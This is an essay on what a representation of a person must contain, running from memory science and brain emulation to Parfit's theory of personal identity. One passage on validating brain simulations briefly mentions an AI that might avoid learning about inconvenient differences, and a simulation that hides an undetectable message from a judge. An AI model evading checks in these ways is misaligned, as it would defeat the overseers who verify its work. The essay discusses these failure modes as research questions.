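# What a representation of a person must contain: short-term memory, specific knowledge or general character

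## The question and the kinds of mental state it concerns

A representation of a person is anything built to stand in for a particular human mind. Examples include a written profile of a patient, a program that answers letters in a particular person's style, and the still hypothetical computer simulation of an individual brain. No representation includes everything, so its builder must choose which parts of the person's mental life to keep. Philosophers of personal identity have debated a closely related question since John Locke. Most of the terms for describing this choice come from psychologists who study memory and personality.

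Suppose someone makes a complete recording of Ana, a translator, at 3 pm on a Tuesday. She is holding a seven-digit phone number in mind and is annoyed by a delay. She also remembers her wedding, knows Portuguese and the way to her office, and is patient and stubborn. Which of these facts must a representation of Ana contain? This is hard to answer without first sorting the facts, because they are of different kinds.

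### What is happening in Ana and what she is disposed to do

Philosophers distinguish occurrences, which are going on at a given time, from dispositions, which are standing tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Leopold, who can be excitable even while relaxed, because being excitable only requires that he would get excited under some conditions. Beliefs can take either form. In the same entry, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous. He holds this belief occurrently on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind, and only as a disposition the rest of the time.

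Ana's phone number and her annoyance are occurrent. Her Portuguese, her patience and (unless she happens to be thinking about it) her memory of the wedding are dispositional. She can be both patient and annoyed, but a builder who took the 3 pm recording at face value would conclude that she is an impatient person. Asking her would not fully solve the problem. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they thought otherwise. He argues that their occurrent judgement diverges from their dispositional belief. What Ana says about herself at 3 pm likewise expresses a judgement of that moment, which is evidence about her dispositions but can diverge from them.

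The distinction has a rough physical counterpart. According to *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* (2023), ongoing activity in networks of neurons holds working memory for tens of seconds at most. Longer-lasting memories survive even when that activity stops, as in a barbiturate overdose or deep cooling of the brain, so they must be stored as some change to the cells themselves. If doctors cooled Ana's brain at 3 pm and warmed it again, we would expect her to wake up remembering the wedding but not the number.

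### Kinds of memory, and character

*Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) sets out the division that most psychologists now use. Short-term memory keeps a few items for about 15 to 20 seconds, or longer if the person keeps rehearsing them. Psychologists tend to call it working memory when the person is also doing something with the items, such as adding them up. George Miller estimated its capacity at seven "chunks", give or take two, where a chunk is whatever the person treats as a single unit. Nelson Cowan later revised the figure to four, give or take one. If Cowan is right, Ana cannot be holding seven separate digits and has presumably grouped them, perhaps into a familiar prefix and two pairs. The grouping draws on things she already knew, so even the most short-lived item on the list depends on her long-term memory.

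Long-term memory has an explicit part, which people can bring to mind and usually put into words, and an implicit part, which shows only in how they perform. Explicit memory includes episodic memory, for particular events such as the wedding, and semantic knowledge, for facts and meanings that people know without remembering learning them. Procedural memory, for skills, is implicit. Ana's Portuguese involves both parts, since the meanings of the words are semantic and speaking them fluently is largely a skill. *Bridging the Gap Between Believing and Memory Functions* (2023) lists everyday routes among the explicit memories, but part of a route may become procedural, since people sometimes set out for work out of habit on a day off.

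A person can lose one of these kinds of mental state and keep another. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, notes that most people with amnesia lose their memories of particular experiences and some facts about their own lives, but remember other facts and still know how to speak or swim. If Ana had amnesia, she might forget the wedding but still be able to translate.

The boundaries between these kinds of memory are not always clear. Finley mentions memories that merge many similar events into one, which are not quite episodes or facts. He also sees no clear place for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), such as Ana's intention to ring the number. Researchers also disagree about whether working memory is a separate system. Some regard it as whichever part of long-term memory is currently active, while others cite brain imaging and differences in performance against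 that view.

Patience and stubbornness belong to character, meaning a person's lasting traits, values, habits of judgement and manner. Psychologists define a trait as a characteristic pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour that holds over time and across the relevant situations. A personality state has the same content but lasts only briefly. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) cites intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for states on the five standard personality dimensions. An intraclass correlation here is the share of the variation in people's momentary states that comes from stable differences between people. The remaining 67 to 82 per cent is variation within the same people from one occasion to the next, though some of it is presumably measurement error.

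Whole trait theory, which *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well-being* (2024) applies to character, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with an average and a spread. On this view, traits can exist even though people's states vary. Ana's patience is how patient she tends to be and how much that varies, and her annoyance at 3 pm is one of the moments included. Her values are a little different. She may believe that accuracy matters more than speed and still hand in rushed work, whereas it makes little sense to call her patient if she almost never is.

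### How passing states become lasting ones

A recording fixes Ana at one moment, but several of the mental states it captures are already changing. She will forget most of the phone number once she stops repeating it. Some of what passes through her mind that afternoon will last through consolidation. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (2026) defines consolidation as the gradual stabilising of new memory traces, which at first fade and suffer interference easily, and their integration into what the person already knows. The idea goes back to Müller and Pilzecker, who in 1900 studied how people learn lists of nonsense syllables.

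Consolidation involves changes at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, over seconds to hours, and the reorganisation of whole brain networks over days to years, according to *Latent persistence in fMRI dynamics during human memory consolidation* (2026). *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024) puts the phase that depends on making new proteins at around six hours after an experience, though it is still unclear under what conditions the brain needs these proteins. If six hours is about right, a recording at 3 pm captures Ana's memories of most of her working day when they are only partly consolidated. Whether a memory lasts depends on other learning and remembering close to it in time as well as on the strength of the experience, according to *Linking new information to a short-lasting memory trace induces consolidation* (2024), so something Ana does at four o'clock may determine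 whether she remembers her lunch.

Some lasting memories may form without first being short-term ones. In *Dissecting the molecular triggers of early and late long-term potentiation*, Wang, Schweizer and colleagues (2026) used light to switch an enzyme called CaMKII on or off in cultured slices of hippocampus, the brain structure on which new episodic memories depend. Switching it on strengthened synapses at once, but the gain had gone a day or two later. Blocking it while they stimulated the neurons prevented the early strengthening, yet a lasting strengthening still developed. The early phase in these experiments lasts from minutes to hours, so it is not the same as holding a phone number in mind, and slices do not remember events. However, the team also cites earlier experiments in which long-term fear memory formed without measurable short-term memory.

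People also gain general knowledge from specific episodes. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, built a computational model of how this could work. The model's hippocampus stores each event in compressed form, as a gist plus whatever details were hard to predict from the gist. It then replays the stored events to a second network, a language model that represents the neocortex (the brain's outer layer). By learning to predict what comes next in the replayed events, this second network picks up regularities that hold across many of them. At recall, it fills out the stored gist with details it predicts, so the simulated memories drift towards what is typical, much as human memories do.

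This is a simulation, and its match with human errors does not show that brains use the same method. But if Ana's memory works similarly, part of what she remembers of her wedding is her knowledge of weddings in general, and a builder could not extract the episode without that knowledge. The conversion is also incomplete. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* (2025) cites brain imaging in which the hippocampus is active when people recall vivid, detailed events from any period of their lives, which suggests that some episodes continue to depend on it.

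Repetition similarly turns choices into habits. If Ana keeps stopping to check every doubtful word, she will eventually do it without deciding to. One could classify this habit as procedural memory or as conscientiousness, and I doubt that any fact settles which it is.

### Why knowledge and passing state do not separate cleanly

In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) argued that philosophers had been describing agents with impossible memories, in which a change to one belief automatically corrects all the related ones. In his alternative, which draws on common sense and the psychology of his time, long-term memory has no practical limit, but a belief stored there has almost no effect. It must enter short-term memory before it can guide an action or serve as a premise. He said short-term memory holds about six chunks for less than half a minute. Its contents need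 not be conscious. A driver deep in conversation, for example, still uses beliefs about the road.

Cherniak's main example is Smith, who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and holds a lit match near the opening to see inside. Smith believes that flames ignite petrol, since he lights bonfires that way, and that the match has a flame, since he would not touch the tip. He does not want to die. Cherniak's explanation is that Smith needed light, so he searched what he had filed in memory under illumination, and his belief about ignition was filed elsewhere. Similarly, for at least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing, but they had filed the first fact with laboratory lore about contamination and did not connect the two.

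One could reply that at the fatal moment Smith does not believe that his match could ignite anything. Cherniak answers that people constantly neglect their beliefs and then act on them again, so on this account they would be changing their minds back and forth all day. It seems better to say that Smith has a stable belief that was not active when he needed it.

Cherniak considers the filing necessary despite its defects, because nobody has time to search a whole memory before each decision. A usable memory has to keep related items together, even though this means missing connections between compartments. Without compartments, recall would be hopelessly slow or haphazard. Too many small ones would break the belief system into fragments, and a few large, sealed ones would make it start to look like more than one person. Much of the filing scheme is learned and differs from person to person.

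Suppose Ana knows that an office closes at three on Tuesdays and that it is now just past three on a Tuesday, but she calls it anyway. Someone with a complete list of her beliefs would predict that she wouldn't call. To predict the call, they would also need to know what was active in her mind and something about how she organizes what she knows.

Cherniak's claim that stored beliefs are inert is probably too strong as he first puts it. He concedes that on some theories new information keeps merging with old knowledge in storage, and that activation may come in degrees. His argument still holds with a weaker claim, because it requires only that some beliefs be much more available than others. It shows that a representation which acts must have some way of selecting a few beliefs to use at a time. It leaves open whether the representation must begin with the particular beliefs that were active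 in Ana at 3 pm.

### Profiles, models, emulations and copies

What a representation must contain also depends on what kind of representation it is. A profile is a passive record about Ana, while a behavioural model produces what she would say or do, by any method. Kocarev and Koteska (2020) make this distinction in *Digital me ontology and ethics*, where they criticise earlier writers for using "digital me" to mean only an archive of personal data. They reserve the term for an agent that learns and makes decisions on behalf of an individual, and they deny that such an agent is an exact copy of anyone.

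An emulation reproduces the workings of Ana's brain as well as her outward behaviour. Whether reproducing those workings adds anything depends partly on what a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves just like a human, but his internal machinery is unknown. Philosophers who identify belief with patterns of action and reaction can say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. Those who think belief requires the right internal structure would want to examine his machinery first, and they would want to do the same with a behavioural model of Ana, however well it spoke Portuguese.

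A copy of Ana, in the strict sense, is exactly like her at the moment of recording. In Parfit's thought experiment, a machine records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a second machine on Mars builds a Replica out of new matter. The Replica has the cut the traveller got while shaving that morning. A Replica of Ana would still be repeating the phone number.

Whether the representation would be Ana depends on what "the same" means, and Parfit separates two senses. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, while being two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is numerically identical, because it is still that ball. People use both senses at once when they say that a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident. In a variant of the story, the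 machine leaves the original traveller alive, and there are then plainly two people, since one feels nothing when the other is pinched. Adding more of Ana's mental states to a representation makes it more like her. Whether any amount of likeness could make it numerically her is a separate dispute. Central to Parfit's view of it is psychological connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at two times.

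### Three candidate answers

One answer to the question about Ana is that a representation of her must contain everything in her mind at the moment of recording. That includes the phone number, the annoyance, her partly consolidated memories of the morning, and whichever beliefs were active. One reason for this view is that all of these help determine what she does next.

Another answer is that it must contain the individual's information, meaning what remains in memory from that person's life. On this view, Ana's memory of the wedding, her Portuguese and her knowledge of the way to the office are essential. What was in her mind at 3 pm can be left out, since Ana herself will have forgotten most of it by the evening.

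The remaining answer is that character is enough. A representation would need Ana's patience, stubbornness, values and way of weighing things up, but it could leave out the wedding altogether. Other people could in principle share this pattern, so this answer requires a type of person to which Ana belongs, and may not require Ana in particular.

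## Deciding what the representation is for

What a representation of Ana must contain depends on what it is for. It may need everything in her mind, only her memories and knowledge, or only her character. What a software emulation of an old computer must contain also depends on its purpose. Programmers usually copy the bits in the computer's memory and the rules for processing them, and ignore the electronics. As Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying particular brains into software, this is enough to reproduce the result of a calculation, but reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed simulation of the circuits.

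Unlike a computer, Ana has no purpose, so perhaps there is a fact about what makes her Ana, and a good representation contains that. But even if there is, the people who want a representation of her often want something else.

### Four uses

Suppose Ana is dying and wants to go on living as an emulation. For her, the project fails if she does not survive as the emulation or if it has no experiences, even if it convinces all her colleagues. Waking up with no memory of her marriage would be a serious loss, though perhaps not a complete failure. Her friends could not check most of this by talking to the emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, likewise says in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that when the goal is to upload a mind, some criteria for success may not show in outward behaviour.

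Ana's agency only wants to predict whether she will accept a rush job on Friday. A representation fails at this if its forecasts are no better than a simple guess, but it doesn't need to contain a mind, or even a single memory. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on how much information separates one person from another, collects evidence that a few facts about a person have some predictive value. In one study it cites, a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 9 to 17 per cent of the variation in people's scores on the five standard personality dimensions. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and predicting a personality score is still far from predicting whether Ana will accept the job.

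A publisher might instead want Ana's judgement on how to translate an ambiguous clause in a contract. This use differs from prediction in how it treats her mistakes. If Ana would misread the clause when tired, a good prediction includes the misreading, but the publisher wants to know what she would say after a night's sleep and a look at the dictionary. The representation fails at this task if it gives an answer that Ana would reject on reflection, even if she would have given that answer when tired.

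Finally, suppose Ana has died and her husband wants something of her to remain. If he wants company, a representation fails when he cannot recognise her in it, and fails more badly if it fondly recalls a wedding dance that never happened. In their review of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) expect this sort of error from a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The report infers this from how such models work and describes no experiment, but the reasoning is good, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

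If the husband wants to preserve her and not to talk to her, a sealed scan of her brain or a box of her letters might achieve that, though neither would keep him company.

The diary model's usefulness therefore depends on who is using it. It could be a decent guide to what Ana would write on subjects she often wrote about. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a model a simulation rather than an emulation and expect it to fail in situations unlike those in the diary. The publisher could use it for routine questions but should worry about unusual ones, and it seems hopeless as a way for Ana to go on living.

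### How close is close enough

In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016), a writer on AI safety, discusses the use that concerns judgement. He imagines telling a powerful AI to scan a human brain and simulate it, so that the simulated person can do valuable thinking faster than a biological brain could. The AI needs to know what counts as a good enough simulation. Yudkowsky calls a simulation adequate if using it in place of the original process gives nearly the same expected value for the intended use. Adequacy therefore depends on the purpose of the simulation, and he says that the term is value-laden.

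Demanding an exact reproduction would not help, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until the later behaviour no longer matches. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic. They also note that brains work despite a good deal of noise, so they suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise in the brain. An emulation of Ana that meets this standard will not do exactly what she does, but it will do something she could have done if the noise had been different. Choosing "delay" where she would have chosen "postponement" would be an acceptable difference.

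Small errors can still add up to a different person. Yudkowsky's example is serotonin, one of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. If some simulated synapses release slightly too much and others slightly too little, at random, the errors may not matter. But if every synapse releases slightly too much, the simulated person could be a psychopath.

The direction of the errors matters. Suppose the simulation is wrong by about 1 per cent at each of a million synapses. If the errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the average error is about a thousandth of 1 per cent, because the average of independent errors shrinks with the square root of their number. If they all fall on the same side, the average error is still 1 per cent. Checking only the size of the error at each synapse would give the same results in both cases. Brains do more than take averages,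 so random errors could still do harm, but errors in the same direction are clearly more dangerous.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky, who would much prefer to check only small pieces of brain, up to perhaps two interacting columns of cortex. His reason is moral, since testing whole simulated brains might mean creating and ending many people. But checks on small pieces are the most likely to miss errors that are tiny everywhere and all in the same direction.

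Yudkowsky argues that requiring a simulation to preserve only what the brain computes still depends on values, because one could equally regard a brain as computing whether its total number of synaptic activations is odd or even. Only what we care about explains why a simulation should preserve Ana's patience and not that result. He hopes that a notion of faithfulness could be simpler than a full list of what people value, even if it forbids some changes that nobody would mind. A builder may therefore not need to name every use in advance, but somebody's view of what matters still decides whether the notion is strict enough.

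### Letting a judge decide

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, proposed a test in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. Under this test, a model is adequate if a capable judge who sees only inputs and outputs finds it hard to tell the model from the original. Ideally, the modeller and the judge are equally competent, and the modeller tries to fool the judge. Engineers train some neural networks this way. For example, one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

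The proposal handles chaos well. The real Ana would not write exactly the same letter if we could replay the afternoon. To reject a letter, a judge who knows her well therefore needs evidence that she would have been unlikely to write it, not just that it differs from the one she wrote.

Yudkowsky thought the approach promising but listed several possible problems, one of which is that good simulations might fail the test. An equally clever judge may always find some difference, especially if the simulation takes shortcuts to run fast. For example, if a model of Ana translated just as she does but never made a typing error, a judge would soon notice, even though the difference would not matter to her publisher. If every simulation that is practical to run fails, the test cannot separate the good ones from the bad. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could fix this, though perhaps not easily.

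In the discussion on Arbital, the website that published the article, Christiano agreed that this was a big problem but observed that it only affects some processes. It disappears if the output is a single bit. If the agency only wants a yes or no from a model of Ana about Friday's job, the model passes if its output is yes about as often as hers would be in the same circumstances, and the judge has no typing to examine.

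Bad simulations might also pass. Christiano's example is a message hidden so well in the output that no judge could detect it, although its presence means the simulation is poor. Yudkowsky worried that a judge who tests only small pieces of brain might find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the accumulated differences gave the simulated person an 80 per cent chance of schizophrenia. He also feared that if the standard is "no differences you know about", an AI might in effect arrange not to know about inconvenient differences.

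A dispute in March 2026 gave a simpler example of how good behaviour can hide a bad model. Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming and looking for food, apparently under the control of an emulated fly brain, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the virtual body already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on and off. It argued that even a random number generator could produce fly-like behaviour in such a body. If the body would walk anyway, watching it walk reveals little about the brain model. The foundation has a stake in the matter because it runs its own project on validating emulations, but its objection does not depend on that.

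Whether either kind of error matters depends on what the representation is for. Christiano said that the judge must be able to detect the *relevant* differences. Leaving out Ana's typing errors doesn't matter to the publisher, but it might matter a lot to a husband who misses them.

### From a human brain to this particular one

Sandberg and Bostrom did not leave success to a single test. Their roadmap sets out nine levels.

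| Level | What the builder has |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each scanned object has a counterpart in the model |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
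| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of normal human behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind that the original brain would have had |
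| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

A level 4 emulation built from a scan of Ana would be a working human mind, but not necessarily hers. It could learn Portuguese but might not already know any. A level 5 emulation must have most of her memories and skills and be more like her brain than like anyone else's. It could meet both conditions and still lack her memory of the wedding.

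The step from level 4 to level 5 may be small compared with the work of reaching level 4. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* argues that human brains have so much in common that turning a generic brain into a particular person's would take much less information than describing the generic one. Part of the argument rests on genetics. In twin studies covering thousands of traits, genetic differences account for about half the variation between people on average, and these differences make up a small part of the genome. This part of the argument applies more to Ana's temperament than to her memories of her wedding, because genes don't encode those memories.

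An emulation could reach level 6a in two rather different ways. It could do a translator's job, which would not require it to resemble Ana at all. Or, at the extreme, people who know Ana could be unable to tell its replies from hers. The second is close to Christiano's test with her acquaintances as the judges, and roughly what her husband wants if he wants company.

Level 6b concerns whether the emulation has experiences, and 6c concerns whether it is Ana, or at least whether she survives in it. Sandberg and Bostrom express 6c in terms of self-concern, so that before the scan it would be rational for Ana to care about the emulation's future as she cares about her own. They do not explain how to achieve the three highest levels, and they admit that it is not obvious how these relate to one another or whether achieving levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them.

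Not every project needs every level of the table. If the husband only wants to preserve Ana, a complete scan might satisfy him, although Sandberg and Bostrom do not count a scan as an emulation. The agency's forecasting model is not in the table, because guessing about Friday does not require a brain scan. If Ana wants to go on living, she needs levels 6b and 6c, and perhaps most of what level 5 requires.

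### The least one must know about the past

Statisticians can say exactly what a representation must contain if it is used for prediction. They call a summary of data *sufficient* for a question if adding the rest of the data would make no difference to the answer. For example, someone estimating a coin's bias can record the number of heads and the number of tosses, and ignore the order of the results.

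Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) apply this idea to things that unfold over time in *Computational Mechanics*. Write $H$ for the whole observed history, $F$ for the future one wants to predict and $S(H)$ for a summary of the history. The summary is sufficient if

$$P(F \mid S(H)) = P(F \mid H)$$

In words, the summary gives every possible future the same probability as the full history does. Many summaries meet this condition, including the history itself. To find the smallest, Shalizi and Crutchfield put two histories in the same group exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for every future. They call these groups causal states. To predict Ana's future, one only needs to know which group her history belongs to. Any other summary that predicts equally well can only divide these groups further. Merging two groups would mix different forecasts and make the predictions less certain.

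Suppose Ana checks every doubtful word, either because a strict teacher trained her to or because she once let an embarrassing mistake into print. If the agency observes only her translations, and both histories lead to the same forecasts about them, the histories belong to the same causal state and a representation can leave out the origin of the habit. Now suppose the observations also include her conversations at dinner, where someone might ask how she became so careful. The two histories lead to different forecasts of her answer, so they belong to different causal states and the representation must include the origin of the habit.

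The summary also depends on how far ahead one wants to predict. Shalizi and Crutchfield construct causal states by grouping histories that give the same forecast for the next observation, then dividing those groups by their forecasts for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. Each step can add distinctions but never removes any. A forecast of everything Ana does over the coming year includes the next ten seconds, so it has to take account of the phone number in her head.

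Forecasting how Ana will behave on one day next year requires different information. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, describe variables that "wash out" when the observations are far apart. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one year's readings are useless for predicting the next year's. The phone number will presumably wash out in the same way, unless the call changes Ana's life, but her patience probably won't, or will do so much more slowly.

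Shalizi and Moore use this to explain how several descriptions of one system can all be correct. Someone predicting a fluid's density at each point must track local densities, which is more detail than predicting the overall average requires. Similarly, an agency that only wants to know how many pages Ana will translate this year can ignore most of what determines her choice of words. The observer chooses what to observe, but the system's behaviour then determines which distinctions matter. So even when two builders agree on a use, one of them can be wrong about what to include.

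All this is harder to apply to a person than to a gas. The basic theory assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time, but Ana learns and ages. Shalizi and Moore explain how to relax that assumption, though a builder would still have to estimate the probabilities from data on only one life. Even without being able to calculate Ana's causal state, the builder can use the definition to decide whether a detail is worth keeping.

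The definition also covers only uses that concern the future. Suppose Ana's letters record a conversation with her grandmother that she has forgotten and that no longer affects anything she does. A sufficient summary for predicting Ana would leave the conversation out, but her husband might treasure the record of it. The formula also can't settle whether an emulation would be Ana, because two candidates could give identical predictions while only one was a continuation of her.

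### Whether keeping everything avoids the choice

One way to answer the question about content without naming a use is to keep everything. Sandberg and Bostrom think an exact material copy of a brain would appear to meet all their criteria, except possibly 6c, but that it would probably contain far more detail than necessary. Keeping everything is a safe answer to what would be enough, but it doesn't help a builder decide what to leave out, and every builder so far has had to leave out nearly everything.

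A less extreme version is more promising. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, a summary that is sufficient for predicting a process supports the best possible predictions under any reasonable way of scoring errors. One publisher may dread late work and another mistranslations, but if both want to predict the same range of Ana's behaviour, one representation can serve them both. The builder has to know what to predict, but not how bad each kind of mistake would be. So the claim that content depends on use is too strong if it means that every new customer needs a new representation of Ana.

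Even a complete copy would leave some choices open. To predict the minute after 3 pm, the agency should run the copy exactly as it is, still annoyed and still remembering the phone number. The publisher would do better to let it calm down first. And if the copy continued Ana's life, it might have its own work to do and decline to help either the agency or the publisher.

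## Deciding whether it must be one particular individual

The translation agency only needs good forecasts from its model of Ana, so the model does not have to be her. But if Ana is dying and hopes to live on as an emulation, the emulation would have to be her, or at least be related to her in whatever way makes ordinary survival worth having. Philosophers disagree about what that relation is, and some think that no amount of copied memory or character could provide it.

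### Memory as the test

John Locke proposed in 1694 that someone today is the same person as someone in the past if they remember, from the inside, what that past person did. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing with it the consciousness of the prince's life. He thought everyone would see that the result was the same person as the prince, though not the same man. If Locke was right, Ana survives wherever her memories of her own experiences do, and a representation of her would strictly need only those episodic memories.

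Locke's test cannot be quite right, because people forget things. Parfit wrote that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. If Ana can't remember locking her front door on Tuesday, the test implies that somebody else locked it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid showed that Locke's memory test leads to a contradiction. A boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard grows up to be an officer, captures an enemy standard, and eventually becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general has completely forgotten it, though he remembers capturing the standard. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is a contradiction because identity is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

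The usual repair counts chains of memories as well as direct ones. The general has no direct memory of the boy's experiences, but each day of his life he remembered something of the day before, and these overlapping memories reach back to the orchard. Under this repair, a representation can contain much less. An emulation of Ana would need enough of her recent memories to form the next link in the chain, but it could lack any memory of the wedding.

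Bishop Joseph Butler, writing before Reid, thought this approach circular. We say that people remember an experience only if they had it. So if an emulation claims to remember Ana's wedding, we need to know whether it is Ana before we can tell whether it really remembers the wedding or only seems to. But we were trying to use its memories to find out whether it is Ana.

Sydney Shoemaker answered Butler in 1970 with the idea of quasi-memory. In Parfit's version, someone quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience through the right kind of cause. This definition leaves open who had the experience. Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into the brain of Jane, who has never been to Italy. She now seems to remember seeing lightning strike a bell tower in Venice. Paul did see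 this, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul. She need not conclude that she is Paul, since that would require many overlapping quasi-memories, and she has only a few.

The causal condition matters for anyone working from records. In Parfit's example, a climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious. The companion later tells him what it was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from being told. Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, similarly distinguishes two ways information can leave a body and return. A man who has forgotten his past and learns about it from his own diary does not remember it just by reading about it. But if a machine stored all the information in his brain during repairs and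 then restored it, we would not hesitate to say that he remembered. By this standard, an emulation made from a scan could perhaps quasi-remember Ana's wedding, whereas a language model trained on her diary could at best know about it.

### Parfit's psychological criterion

Parfit counts other direct links besides memory. One is the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out. There is also a link whenever a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature persists, so Ana's knowledge of Portuguese and her patience count too. Ana today might be connected to Ana yesterday by only one link or by several thousand.

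Parfit does not think anyone can say precisely how many are enough, but he offers a threshold. Let $n$ be the number of direct links that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person, and $c$ the number that hold over some particular day for Ana. There is enough connectedness if

$$c \geq \tfrac{1}{2}n$$

Parfit calls this strong connectedness. It is not transitive, so it cannot be what identity consists in. Ana today is strongly connected to Ana yesterday, who was strongly connected to Ana the day before, but she has few direct links to herself twenty years ago. Psychological continuity, the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, is transitive along a single life. Parfit's full criterion is that X today is the same person as Y at some past time if and only if

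1. X is psychologically continuous with Y,
2. this continuity has the right kind of cause, and
3. it has not taken a branching form.

Being the same person, on this view, just consists in facts like these.

People who accept the criterion can disagree about what must cause the continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the person's brain, so an emulation on a computer fails however complete it is. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause. Parfit thinks we need not choose between them. Suppose artificial eyes gave a blind person visual experiences that reliably matched what was in front of them. This would be just as good as seeing, even if someone insisted that it was not really seeing because it lacked the normal cause. Parfit thinks that continuity with an unusual cause is likewise just as good as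 continuity with the normal one.

Suppose a drug destroys everything Ana learned, thought or decided between two and three o'clock. She loses perhaps a few dozen psychological links and keeps thousands, so she survives easily. An emulation built from a scan at two would be in much the same position, even if Ana had lived until three. It would lack whatever she decided at half past two, just as Parfit, after taking one of his sleeping pills, lost whatever he had thought in his last half-hour awake.

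Suppose Ana loses all her episodic memories overnight. Locke would have said that she was gone. Parfit thinks a person can survive complete amnesia, because the other links are important enough to preserve identity. Whether his threshold gives this result depends on how we count the links. If an ordinary day involves 4,000 links and 1,500 of Ana's are episodic memories, losing them leaves 2,500, which is more than half. If 2,500 are episodic memories, she keeps only 1,500, and the threshold no longer guarantees that she survives. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could replace them with real ones, because Parfit gives no rule for counting links. Ana's memory of the wedding, for example, could be one link or one for each guest she remembers.

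Counting links gives a stranger result if Ana loses her character but keeps everything else. Patience, stubbornness and a few dozen other traits are a small share of several thousand links, so she would easily pass the threshold. Most people who knew her would think she had lost far more than that, and in experiments people often treat moral character as more important to identity than memory. On the narrow version, the cause of the change also matters. Ana's character would be continuous if she became impatient through age or grief, however great the change, but not if a surgeon made her impatient by tampering with her brain.

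Gradual losses don't break continuity, so someone who lived for a thousand years could lose every memory, aim and trait of her youth and still satisfy the criterion throughout. Parfit therefore denies that continuity is all we should care about. He imagines learning that in two days the only experiences he will remember are tomorrow's. There would still be continuity of memory, but he and most other people would deeply regret the loss. For the same reason, Ana has reason to care when the builder makes the snapshot. Emulations made when she is forty and when she is ninety could both continue the life of the bride, but the later one might retain very little of her.

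### The Branch-Line Case

A perfect match of contents does not settle who someone is. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the teletransporter's scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. His Replica on Mars talks to him over the intercom and tries to console him. The Replica loves the traveller's wife, will look after his children, and has all the intentions needed to finish his book. Parfit says this would console him a little.

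The Replica in the Branch-Line Case has the same memories, traits and intentions as the one who steps out on Mars when the machine works normally and destroys the original. Both came from a scan. Yet if any reliable cause will do, the criterion implies that the Replica is the traveller in the normal case but not in the Branch-Line Case. The only relevant difference is that the original is still alive on Earth in the Branch-Line Case, so examining the Replica would not reveal which case he was in.

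Williams thought this was a reason to reject any criterion that combines memory and character with a rule against rivals. If the rule covers only present rivals, someone could turn the Replica into the traveller just by killing the man on Earth. Similarly, a company running two emulations of Ana could make one of them Ana by deleting the other. Williams accepted that a rule against rivals at any time would avoid this result, but he expected it to have other problems.

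Parfit agrees that it would be absurd for so much to depend on a rival, but he concludes instead that what matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause. The traveller has this relation to his Replica, so in Parfit's view dying while the Replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. A brief overlap between the two lives makes almost no difference, but an overlap of forty years would, because by then the Replica would have lived a long life of his own. Parfit admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe.

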